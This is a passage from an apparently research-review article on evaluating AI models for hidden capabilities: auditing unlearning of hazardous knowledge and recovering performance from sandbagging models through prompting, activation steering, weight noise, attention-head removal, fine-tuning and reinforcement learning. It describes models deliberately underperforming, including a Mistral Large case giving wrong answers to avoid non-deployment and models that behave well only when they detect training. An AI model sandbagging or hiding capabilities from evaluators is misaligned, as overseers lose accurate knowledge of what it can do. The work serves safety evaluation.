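Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model want a readout to find none of it. Dingeto applied PIR to models unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's activations on unwanted material. In Gemma-2-9B, PIR's accuracy on questions the original model could answer fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity for unlearning, accuracy fell to 0.34 on that subject but only from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

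Dingeto calls this erasure, but defines erased knowledge as knowledge that no prompt, password or trigger brings back while the weights stay the same. Dingeto acknowledges that more training might still recover it. PIR also can't show whether training removed the knowledge or disrupted it, since either could leave the recorded vectors without the usual difference between right and wrong options. RMU disrupts activations by design, so we would expect a readout to fail even if much of the knowledge were still in the weights.

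Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. They give both versions the same text and ask how much the activations reveal about $Y$, whether that text was part of the data to forget. If $B$ stands for the activations before unlearning and $U$ for those after, then

$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{only }B}+I_{\text{shared}},\qquad I(Y;U)=I_{\text{only }U}+I_{\text{shared}}.$$

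Unlearning removed the part found only in $B$. Goel and colleagues call the shared part residual knowledge. They estimate it by training one probe on each version and penalising the two probes for disagreeing. If the probes agree and can still predict $Y$, both versions must contain the information the probes use. The table gives the residual knowledge in bits for models that had learned about invented authors and then unlearned some of them.

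| Unlearning method | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Retraining without the data | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The last row is a control, a model that never saw the unwanted data. It has almost no residual knowledge, so the other figures can't just reflect differences in wording between the two sets of text. Tests of the models' outputs ranked the unlearning methods differently. On Gemma, NPO and SimNPO tied on a standard measure of forgetting, although NPO left nearly twice as much residual knowledge, and RMU did worse on that measure despite leaving the least. Residual knowledge also predicted how easily an attacker could reverse the unlearning by retraining the model. Its correlation with the success of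 these attacks was 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model remembers its training data.

The estimate is a lower bound on the shared information. A high value is therefore good evidence that something remains, but the low values for RMU don't show that little remains, because the information could be in a form these probes can't use. The audit also tests only whether a model can recognise a text as part of the data to forget. A model might recognise an invented author's name without being able to answer any questions about the author, or the other way round.

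A study from Anthropic's fellows programme found that models can score poorly on a test and still retain much of the knowledge it covers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined 23 public models that had gone through unlearning, using WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with a cyberattack. On the usual test, where the model picks a letter, accuracy had fallen towards chance. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

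The choice of format can matter in other unlearned models too. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) attributes the low accuracy of some of them to answers that aren't a single letter from A to D. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (November 2026) reported that standard tests could make information look forgotten, while different questions and strategic prompts gave different results.

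Shone and Dunlap also looked at how the models' scores fell. In the methods that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, and the added noise disrupted the calculation of the answer. Other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. In models made with K-FADE and CUT, removing one direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

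This evidence came largely from elicitation, which changes the test by asking for the text of an answer, or changes the model by restoring neurons or removing a direction. A readout that found nothing could not have shown that the knowledge would return after such a small change. Such a null result is also uncertain. In a Qwen model unlearned with NPO, PIR's accuracy on biology was 0.38, barely above the 0.35 for unknown questions, yet Goel and colleagues found residual knowledge after NPO, and Shone and Dunlap found signs of a suppressed answer. The three studies used different subjects and different copies of the models, so the results may all be correct, but PIR's result alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

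The study of 23 models tested whether the right answer ranked first among a few options. That is much less demanding than helping someone carry out an attack, which the researchers did not test. The other nine models might have kept knowledge that this measure missed. Inc. Russia adds that the results apply to the models and methods in the study and do not show that complete removal is impossible.

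### What separates the strong results from the weak ones

The strongest results come from comparing a model with itself. PIR learns from honest answers by the same network, and the Institute's first experiments compared one network with and without an instruction to sandbag. Any quirks of the network appear on both sides of such a comparison, so they can't be mistaken for concealment. The blue team had no honest version of the models it was judging, so it used a different network as its reference and could not tell whether a high probe score came from sandbagging, double negatives or a poor choice of ordinary conversations. The same problem underlies the false alarms on harmless fine-tuned models described earlier.

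How well a readout works also depends on what it is used to detect. PIR tests which of four options a model recognises as correct, and the three wrong options control for everything else about the question. A general honesty probe has no such control and must score a whole transcript on a scale that shifts from one model to the next. But PIR's approach requires a list of possible answers. Dingeto extended it to short factual questions by collecting candidate answers from the model itself, and the detector reached an area under the curve of 0.776 on one model. Nobody can list the possible answers to a long hacking task this way. The knowledge needed for one step might also be readable in a model that can't complete the whole task.

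How a model learned to hold back may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Models that imitate a weaker one were harder to read in both Dingeto's and the Institute's experiments, perhaps because they never work out the right answer. Yet Cedar also imitated a weaker model, and the honesty probes gave it consistently high scores. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether Cedar is an exception or whether its training left a clearer trace. To find out, researchers would have to train dozens of concealing and incapable models separately, fix one threshold in advance, and count the errors on models not used to choose it.

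## What do elicitation tests recover, and with how much help?

Fine-tuning a model on a few correct answers usually recovers most of a capability that researchers have hidden in it. Milder methods, such as changing the prompt or adding noise to the weights, need less help but are less reliable. The hardest cases so far are models that can distinguish training from real use, and models with extra training that scrambles their activations when the prompt lacks the password that unlocks the capability.

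Many studies report the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers:

$$R=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{locked score}}{\text{honest score}-\text{locked score}}.$$

The locked score is what the model gets when it holds back. If the locked score is 20%, the honest score is 80%, and the score after elicitation is 65%, $R$ is 75%. $R$ is negative if the method lowers the model's score, and above 100% if the model ends up scoring higher than its honest score. Researchers can calculate $R$ only if they already know the honest score, as they do for model organisms.

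### Changing only the prompt

The mildest methods change the model's input without changing its weights. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply, such as a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that few-shot prompting did not help with their password-locked models, even a maths model they had not trained to ignore solved examples. They also tried simple jailbreaks and password guesses, but only prompts containing something very close to the real password raised the score.

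*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, while steering failed, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

*The Elicitation Game* used ordinary password-locked models and a harder kind called circuit-broken models. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain how to make one. The researcher starts with a password-locked model and trains it again, so that whenever the password is absent, the activations in a band of middle layers point in a different direction from before. The training measures this with cosine similarity,

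$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the old and new vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Every layer in the band adds its own push, so correcting the vector at one layer does not stop the next layer from pushing it away again. With the password, the model still works normally.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues later tried several methods on Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. A "base" model has learned only to predict text, while an "instruct" model has also learned to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

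| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
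| Trained adjustments to chosen attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On three of the four models, a prefill did about as well as any kind of training, or better. On the circuit-broken instruct model, no method got above 40%. Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, possibly because Niyigaba and colleagues trained on examples from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Hofstätter and colleagues had locked their models on WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons and for cyberattacks.

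Prompting can also lower the score. Niyigaba and colleagues tested ordinary models instructed to underperform. On MMLU, a prefill raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 68% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 47% to 42%. Five solved examples lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who tried only one of these prompts on one model could easily conclude that the model had no hidden capabilities.

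### Steering the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tried this on Llama-3.3-70B, using vectors related to whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Vectors from probes had almost no effect on how much the model sandbagged on WMDP. Components from a sparse autoencoder recovered some of the lost performance, but perhaps only because they disrupted the model. A short addition to the prompt worked better than either.

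Le and colleagues think that earlier attempts failed because adding a vector may not move the activations far enough. They ran password-locked models on about 40 questions with and without the password, and took the average difference in activations as a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They then set each activation's position along $v$ to $t^\star$, its average value in the honest runs:

$$h\;\mapsto\;h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^\star v.$$

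In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 60% of the way to the unlocked value, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of that distance, and it recovered about a third of the hidden performance on average. Setting it to the honest value at five layers recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning, across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

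Recovery also depends on which layer is changed. In Tan and colleagues' account, early layers write a "hold back" signal along one direction, and a later layer reads it and selects an answer. Changing the signal works only between the last layer that writes it and the layer that reads it. A change at a single well-chosen layer recovered the capability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

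This method needs honest runs from the model under test, though not correct answers. Two honest runs and two locked ones were enough to recover 97%, but an evaluator who can get honest runs usually doesn't need to unlock the model. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28%. A direction learned from a model instructed to sandbag recovered roughly nothing from a password-locked one. Directions did carry over between subjects, and a few honest runs on school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on questions about dangerous knowledge.

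Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, replace the honest runs with correct answers. For each question with a known answer, they take the model's scores for the options and choose a target in which the right option beats the best wrong one by 5. They then look for one vector $x$ that moves the scores for all the questions towards their targets when they add it to the activations at one layer. If $J$ describes how the scores respond to a small change in $x$, and $\Delta\gamma$ is the total change they want in the scores, $x$ should move at a rate $\dot x$ that satisfies

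$$J\,\dot x=\Delta\gamma.$$

With 40 four-option questions, this gives 160 equations for the thousands of numbers in $x$, so there are many solutions. Tan and colleagues got better results on new questions by using only the five directions that affect the scores most, even though the scores then missed their targets. They suspect that the other directions mostly fit quirks of the 40 questions. The average accuracy of six locked models rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% after fine-tuning and 92% for the honest models. The vectors were nearly at right angles to those from honest runs, so very different changes can unlock the same model.

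But these locks are unusually easy to notice. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores 5% must be able to identify most of the right answers in order to avoid them. In the largest models that Le and colleagues unlocked, the password raised scores by 96 to 98 percentage points, so the locked scores must also have been below 5%. Cedar, the auditing-game model that made a weaker model's mistakes, did not show this sign of hidden ability.

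Le and colleagues also tested models that hid their programming skill by imitating a weaker model. Setting the activations recovered 92% to 105% of the hidden performance in three models specialised for code. It recovered only 39% in a general-purpose model, and applying the same change when the password was present lowered that model's score by 22 percentage points.

Capabilities were harder to recover from circuit-broken models. On the one Le and colleagues built, setting the activations made the score slightly worse, and even fine-tuning recovered less than 20%. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, setting the activations seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at the scores for the answer letters. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they required a coherent answer. A test that scores only the answer letter can therefore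 greatly overstate what a model can do.

Tan and colleagues restored full performance in their circuit-broken models. They ran each model on its password once, saved the data its attention heads stored for those tokens, and inserted it into later runs at every layer. This confirms that circuit-breaking had left the capability in place. An evaluator wouldn't normally have the password, but Tan and colleagues were surprised to find that its exact content mattered little.

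### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, looked for hidden capabilities by adding random noise to models' weights. Training has tuned an honest model's weights to give good answers, so random changes should lower its score. A model that conceals a capability also has something that suppresses it. If the noise disrupts the suppression before it disrupts the capability, the score goes up.

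They added an independent random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. With $b$ for the score without noise and $m$ for the best score with noise, they calculated the improvement ratio

$$\phi=\frac{m}{b}.$$

The table shows some of the results. The concealing models had an instruction to underperform unless the table says otherwise.

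| Model and test | $\phi$ when honest | $\phi$ when holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school maths, password-locked | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, dangerous knowledge, password-locked | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral-7B, dangerous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, dangerous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
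| Mistral Large, school maths, no instruction to underperform | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio rose more for the concealing version in every comparison. A simple classifier given only $\phi$ was right 96% of the time on models it had not trained on. But honest models can also have ratios above 1, because $m$ is the best of about 500 noisy copies and some will do slightly better by luck. Llama-3-8B's ratio was 1.14 when it was honest about maths and 1.18 when it was hiding dangerous knowledge, so a threshold that works on both tests would have to fall in the narrow gap between them.

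A high ratio doesn't always mean that the capability has returned. If a model answers only 5% of four-option questions correctly because it avoids the right answers, noise that made it guess at random would raise its score to 25% and give a ratio of 5. The maths tests are better evidence because they have no options to guess from.

The Mistral Large experiment comes closest to showing a model that holds back on its own. The prompt encouraged the model to do its best, but the files it had to read included a developer's note saying the model would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It got about two-thirds of 30 problems right, and in some of its reasoning it mentioned giving wrong answers to stay under the threshold. Two noisy copies got all 30 right and didn't mention the note's incentives. The test was small, though, and an evaluator without an answer key could not have told which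 noisy copies to trust.

Later studies had much less success with noise. Le and colleagues recovered between 0% and 3% from their eleven password-locked models. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, noise left both password-locked models below the guessing rate and the circuit-broken ones at almost zero. The locks, the amounts of noise and the methods for choosing the best copy may all have differed, so it is hard to say why noise worked on the two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested. They also warn that noise may work less well on harder tasks, where it could destroy the capability before it removes the suppression.

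### Removing attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues make a more targeted change. They record the output of every attention head on 400 questions, once with a prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to underperform. For each condition, they link the 25% of pairs of heads whose outputs vary together most strongly. They also sort the heads into groups that tend to vary together when the model is honest. With $M$ heads in total, they calculate

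$$k_i=\frac{\text{links from head } i \text{ to its own group}}{M-1},\qquad \Delta_i=k_i^{\text{holding back}}-k_i^{\text{honest}}.$$

A negative $\Delta_i$ means the head has fewer links to its group when the model holds back. The researchers choose the heads with the most negative values in each group and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

Removing the chosen heads raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 53% and Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 65%. Removing the same number of random heads left them at 22% and 27%. Across all four models in the main experiment, removing the chosen heads lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 percentage points, so these heads seem to matter more for holding back than for answering questions.

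Training a small adjustment to each chosen head on four correct answers, instead of removing the head, raised the scores to 71% and 70%. Fine-tuning all the weights on four answers gave averages of 68% and 64%, but the results for Qwen varied greatly from run to run. With 16 answers, fine-tuning all the weights scored slightly higher on Qwen, at 74% against 71%.

An evaluator needs an honest run to choose which heads to adjust. For the password-locked and circuit-broken models, Niyigaba and colleagues used a prefilled run instead, because the prefill had already recovered part of the hidden performance. Adjusting the heads then did little or no better than the prefill on three of the four models in the earlier table. The clearest gain was on the circuit-broken instruct model, where the adjustments raised accuracy from 25% with the prefill alone to 39%.

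Combining methods can also work less well than using one alone. On MMLU, removing heads from Mistral-24B gave 53% on its own but only 37% when combined with a prefill. An evaluator therefore has to test each method separately as well as in combination.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Greenblatt and colleagues invented password-locked models to find out when fine-tuning is enough to reveal a hidden capability. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the locked model on solutions written by GPT-4, without the password.

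Training on one solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and maths, but recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred answers. A worked solution has many tokens that all push the model towards good work, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter that the model can memorise.

The quality of the answers also matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell well short of their hidden level. Even good answers can fail if they are hard for the model to imitate. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, reference answers left a large gap, but answers from the strong model hidden by the lock closed almost all of it.

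Fine-tuning on one locked subject often unlocked others. A model locked in both programming and maths improved at both after training on either, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that wasn't locked helped much less. Taylor and colleagues saw the same limit with Oak, which stayed locked on hacking puzzles after training on other tests. An evaluator who doesn't know what a model is hiding may therefore need at least one correct answer for every test.

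Greenblatt and colleagues also checked whether adding their locks late had made them easy to remove. They trained tiny networks on a toy task, some with the lock from the start and others with the lock added afterwards. The networks locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. Real language models are much larger and learn far more varied tasks, so this result may not apply to them.

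### When nobody can supply correct answers

For tasks beyond human ability, an evaluator may be able to recognise a good answer without being able to write one. Reinforcement learning suits this case because the model produces its own answers, an evaluator or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried a version called expert iteration. In each round, the locked model wrote 640 answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism, if the locked model was already right often enough. The method worked less well on maths when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves those problems. It failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens.

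The failure follows from how reinforcement learning works. In a simple version, the model writes $N$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a prompt $x$, each earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the weights change in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$. If every answer is wrong, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. Suppose a locked model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts. Fifty rounds of 640 answers would then have only a 3% chance of including one.

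A model that holds back on purpose could cause this failure by never trying the right answer. Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a study described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. One team trained the model to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when its instructions told it to. A second team tried to recover its ability in olympiad maths, science and programming, with ten verified answers and help from a much weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

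Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. When the weaker model graded its answers, the sandbagging model learned to write convincing wrong ones, so its rewards rose but its accuracy didn't. When the team used only the ten verified problems, the model never tried the correct answers, so it had nothing to learn from.

Imitation worked much better. Fine-tuning on the ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99% of the model's performance. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini, many of which may have been wrong, recovered 85% to 94%. With answers from Llama-3.1-8B, recovery in maths fell to 40%.

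The most reliable method was to train the model first to imitate the weaker model and then with reinforcement learning. This recovered 88% to 99%, even with Llama-3.1-8B as the supervisor. Ryd and colleagues think that imitation disrupts the model's tendency to give wrong answers, so it gives some correct ones that reinforcement learning can reward. The method is only slightly better than using ten verified answers alone, so reinforcement learning adds most when nobody can verify even ten.

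This approach stops working well if the model can tell whether it is in training. The model can then answer correctly during training, so training has nothing to correct, and hold back again afterwards. When the first team gave the model clues about whether it was in training, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement learning undid part of the gain from imitation.

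### Models that nobody trained to hold back

Researchers deliberately trained or instructed almost all of these models to hold back. Mistral Large had no such instruction, but the researchers wrote the note that gave it a reason to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a model that came to hold back without anyone intending it could be harder to unlock. Its underperformance might depend on context in more complicated ways than a password-locked model's does. Researchers also train password-locked models to do the task well when given the password, which may make the good behaviour easier to bring back. Finally, some of a password-locked model's default answers are right because they imitate a model that was trying to do the task. This gives reinforcement learning a starting point that it might not have in a real case.

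Le and colleagues created the sandbagging with reinforcement learning, which is somewhat closer to a natural case. They rewarded a small Qwen model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested a test, and varied the wording so that there was no fixed password. Setting the model's activations to their honest values still recovered 99%. But when they used reinforcement learning on four models that wrote out their answers freely, they could not unlock three of them without making the text less fluent. Sandbagging may be harder to undo when it affects many tokens rather than one answer letter.

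Long tasks could be harder still. Ryd and colleagues used short problems with one answer each, while a model doing research or managing software could hold back by reading the wrong file or introducing an error that nobody finds. No experiment has measured how many correct examples it would take to get full performance from a large model that had learned on its own to hold back on such work.

The table compares the main methods. All of them also need a way to grade answers, so that the evaluator can tell whether the score has gone up.

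| Method | Access needed | Correct answers needed | Share recovered | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill or solved examples | Prompt and start of the reply | None for a prefill, five for examples | Changes of −16 to +72 points in models told to underperform | Can lower the score |
| Setting activations to honest values | Activations during the run | None, but at least two honest runs | 94–101% on eleven password locks | Circuit-broken models |
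| Activation Flow | Activations and gradients | 40 | About 92% on average | A vector fitted to one question usually fails on others |
| Noise | Changing the weights | None | 0–3% on eleven password locks, but all of it for Mistral Large | Many locks survive the noise |
| Removing attention heads | Activations during the run | None | Gains of 29 and 38 points on MMLU in two models | Needs an honest run or a good substitute |
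| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Training | One to a few hundred | 90–103% on eleven password locks | Examples from the wrong subject, and some circuit-broken models |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Training | None | Between nothing and most of it | The model never tries a correct answer |
| Imitating a weaker model, then reinforcement learning | Training | Ten at most | 88–99% | Falls to 36% in maths if the model can recognise training |

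## How can the effort of elicitation be measured?

Researchers have measured the effort of elicitation by the number of parameters they train, the information a model gains from training, the length of an optimised prompt, and the improvement from training with rewards unrelated to correctness. These measures can only give an upper bound on the effort needed, because somebody may find an easier method.

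### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can uncover knowledge a model already had, or it can teach the model something new. If an evaluator fine-tunes a suspect model on 100,000 chemistry questions and its score rises from 25% to 70%, the rise alone doesn't show which happened. With a password-locked model, researchers know that the capability was there before they hid it. For an unfamiliar model, the evaluator needs to compare the amount of training used with the amount needed to teach the same skill to a similar model that lacks it. If that model also needs 100,000 questions, the gain is no sign of a hidden capability. If the suspect model needs only ten questions where the other needs 100,000, it probably knew most of the chemistry already.

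*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behaviour a model can already reach, and creation as expanding the range of behaviour it can reach. The type of training is not enough to tell which has occurred. Supervised training on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does.

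### Counting trained parameters

One measure of effort is the smallest number of parameters an evaluator has to train to reach a given score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures progress against the gap in score between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, which can change billions of weights. In its experiments, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of that gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

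Such a small change can add little new knowledge. Ten parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 160 bits, so training can choose among at most $2^{160}$ versions of the model. 160 bits are far too few to store a chemistry textbook but enough for a simple rule, such as "answer in French". A low count of trained parameters is therefore better evidence of elicitation when the task needs a lot of knowledge.

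Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the count further by making many weights depend on a few trained numbers. They replace a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the main components of $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, the score reached 95%.

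The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the training method. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations has to learn irrelevant details, such as wording, along with useful ones. In reinforcement learning, the rewards separate good answers from bad ones, and details that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out. An evaluator who had tried only supervised training would have greatly overestimated how many parameters the task needed.

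A count of 13 also leaves out much of the work. In every run, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and wrote four answers to each problem each time, for a total of 90,000 graded answers. The researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the best. Some of the gain may also have little to do with maths, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88% on the same test, a figure taken from earlier work. The difference between 76% and 88% could come from the prompt or from how the test extracts answers.

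Counting examples instead of parameters has a similar problem. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions recovered substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. The count of 29 leaves out the effort of building DeepSeek R1, the model that produced the solutions.

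### Measuring the information gained from training

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure effort in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions. If the model assigns probability $q$ to the right answer, sending it takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so later answers should take fewer bits to send.

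Some of the cost would remain even if they had started with the fully trained model. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts that part. For $n$ training examples,

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the cost of sending answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average cost on new questions. If the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but it won't get better at predicting new ones. EDL is then about zero however long the training lasts.

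One toy model represents elicitation. A language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose it can give all three kinds of answer perfectly and only has to learn which kind the evaluator wants. The first example takes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, to encode and shows which kind is wanted. Later examples take no further bits, so EDL stays at 1.6 bits.

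Another toy model represents teaching. The task consists of many separate concepts, and the model has to see an example of each. In a version with 100 equally common concepts, each answer adds 2 bits to the EDL if the concept is new and nothing if the model has seen it before. Covering all 100 concepts takes about 519 examples on average, and the EDL ends at 200 bits. The table shows the expected EDL per example in the two cases.

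| Training examples | Choosing among three known kinds of answer | Learning 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 20 | 0.08 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 100 | 0.02 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 180 | 0.01 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 500 | 0.003 bits | 0.38 bits |

EDL per example falls from the start in the elicitation case, but first rises in the teaching case, because an example of one concept barely improves the test score while the model still lacks most of the others. Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in Llama and Qwen models. When they taught a model multiplication in advance, training on another task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count*, which also measures EDL in real models, reports that a few bits from a single example sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best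 performance.

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average, although a surprising answer can provide many bits by ruling out many possible rules. Donoway and colleagues overstate this when they argue that a single yes-or-no answer can provide many bits. Their formal result assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed answer and that the same number of rules predict each possible answer. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many possible answers as rules. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so the result applies only when there are two rules, and the answer then provides one bit.

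EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so it isn't a fixed property of the model and the task. Learning the format of an answer can add to EDL, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer. A model that hides its ability could also distort the measure. If it gives the right option a probability of one in 1,000, the first answer takes about 10 bits to encode, compared with 2 bits for a model that guesses among four options. The concealing model could then have a higher EDL at first than a model that knows nothing.

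### Measuring the length of an optimised prompt

A soft prompt is a series of vectors that a researcher inserts into a model's input and adjusts by gradient descent, while leaving the weights unchanged. Unlike ordinary tokens, the vectors don't have to correspond to words. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors as a measure of how far a model is from a behaviour. If $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on task $D$ with an optimised prompt of $n$ vectors, the distance to a target loss $T$ is

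$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{n: L(M,D,n)\le T\}.$$

When there is no obvious target, Nordby looks for the length beyond which adding more vectors barely helps. The table gives the losses for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

| Vectors in the prompt | Repeating a one-token string | Finding a path on a grid | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
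| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| 512 | – | – | 0.99 |

The shortest tested prompt that reached the target loss of 1 had 4 vectors for repetition and pathfinding, and 512 for chess. But the same loss can reflect different levels of ability on different tasks. Even with the best chess prompts, the models struggled to produce legal moves, and Nordby thinks the longer prompts may mostly have improved surface features such as the format of a move.

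The experiment closest to uncovering a hidden capability used TinyLlama, a small model with a pretrained version and a version trained for chat. The chat version was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss 0.025 higher. When each version was given a prompt of 64 vectors, the difference shrank to 0.009. The prompt therefore undid much of the effect of chat training on this measure, although the model kept some chat habits.

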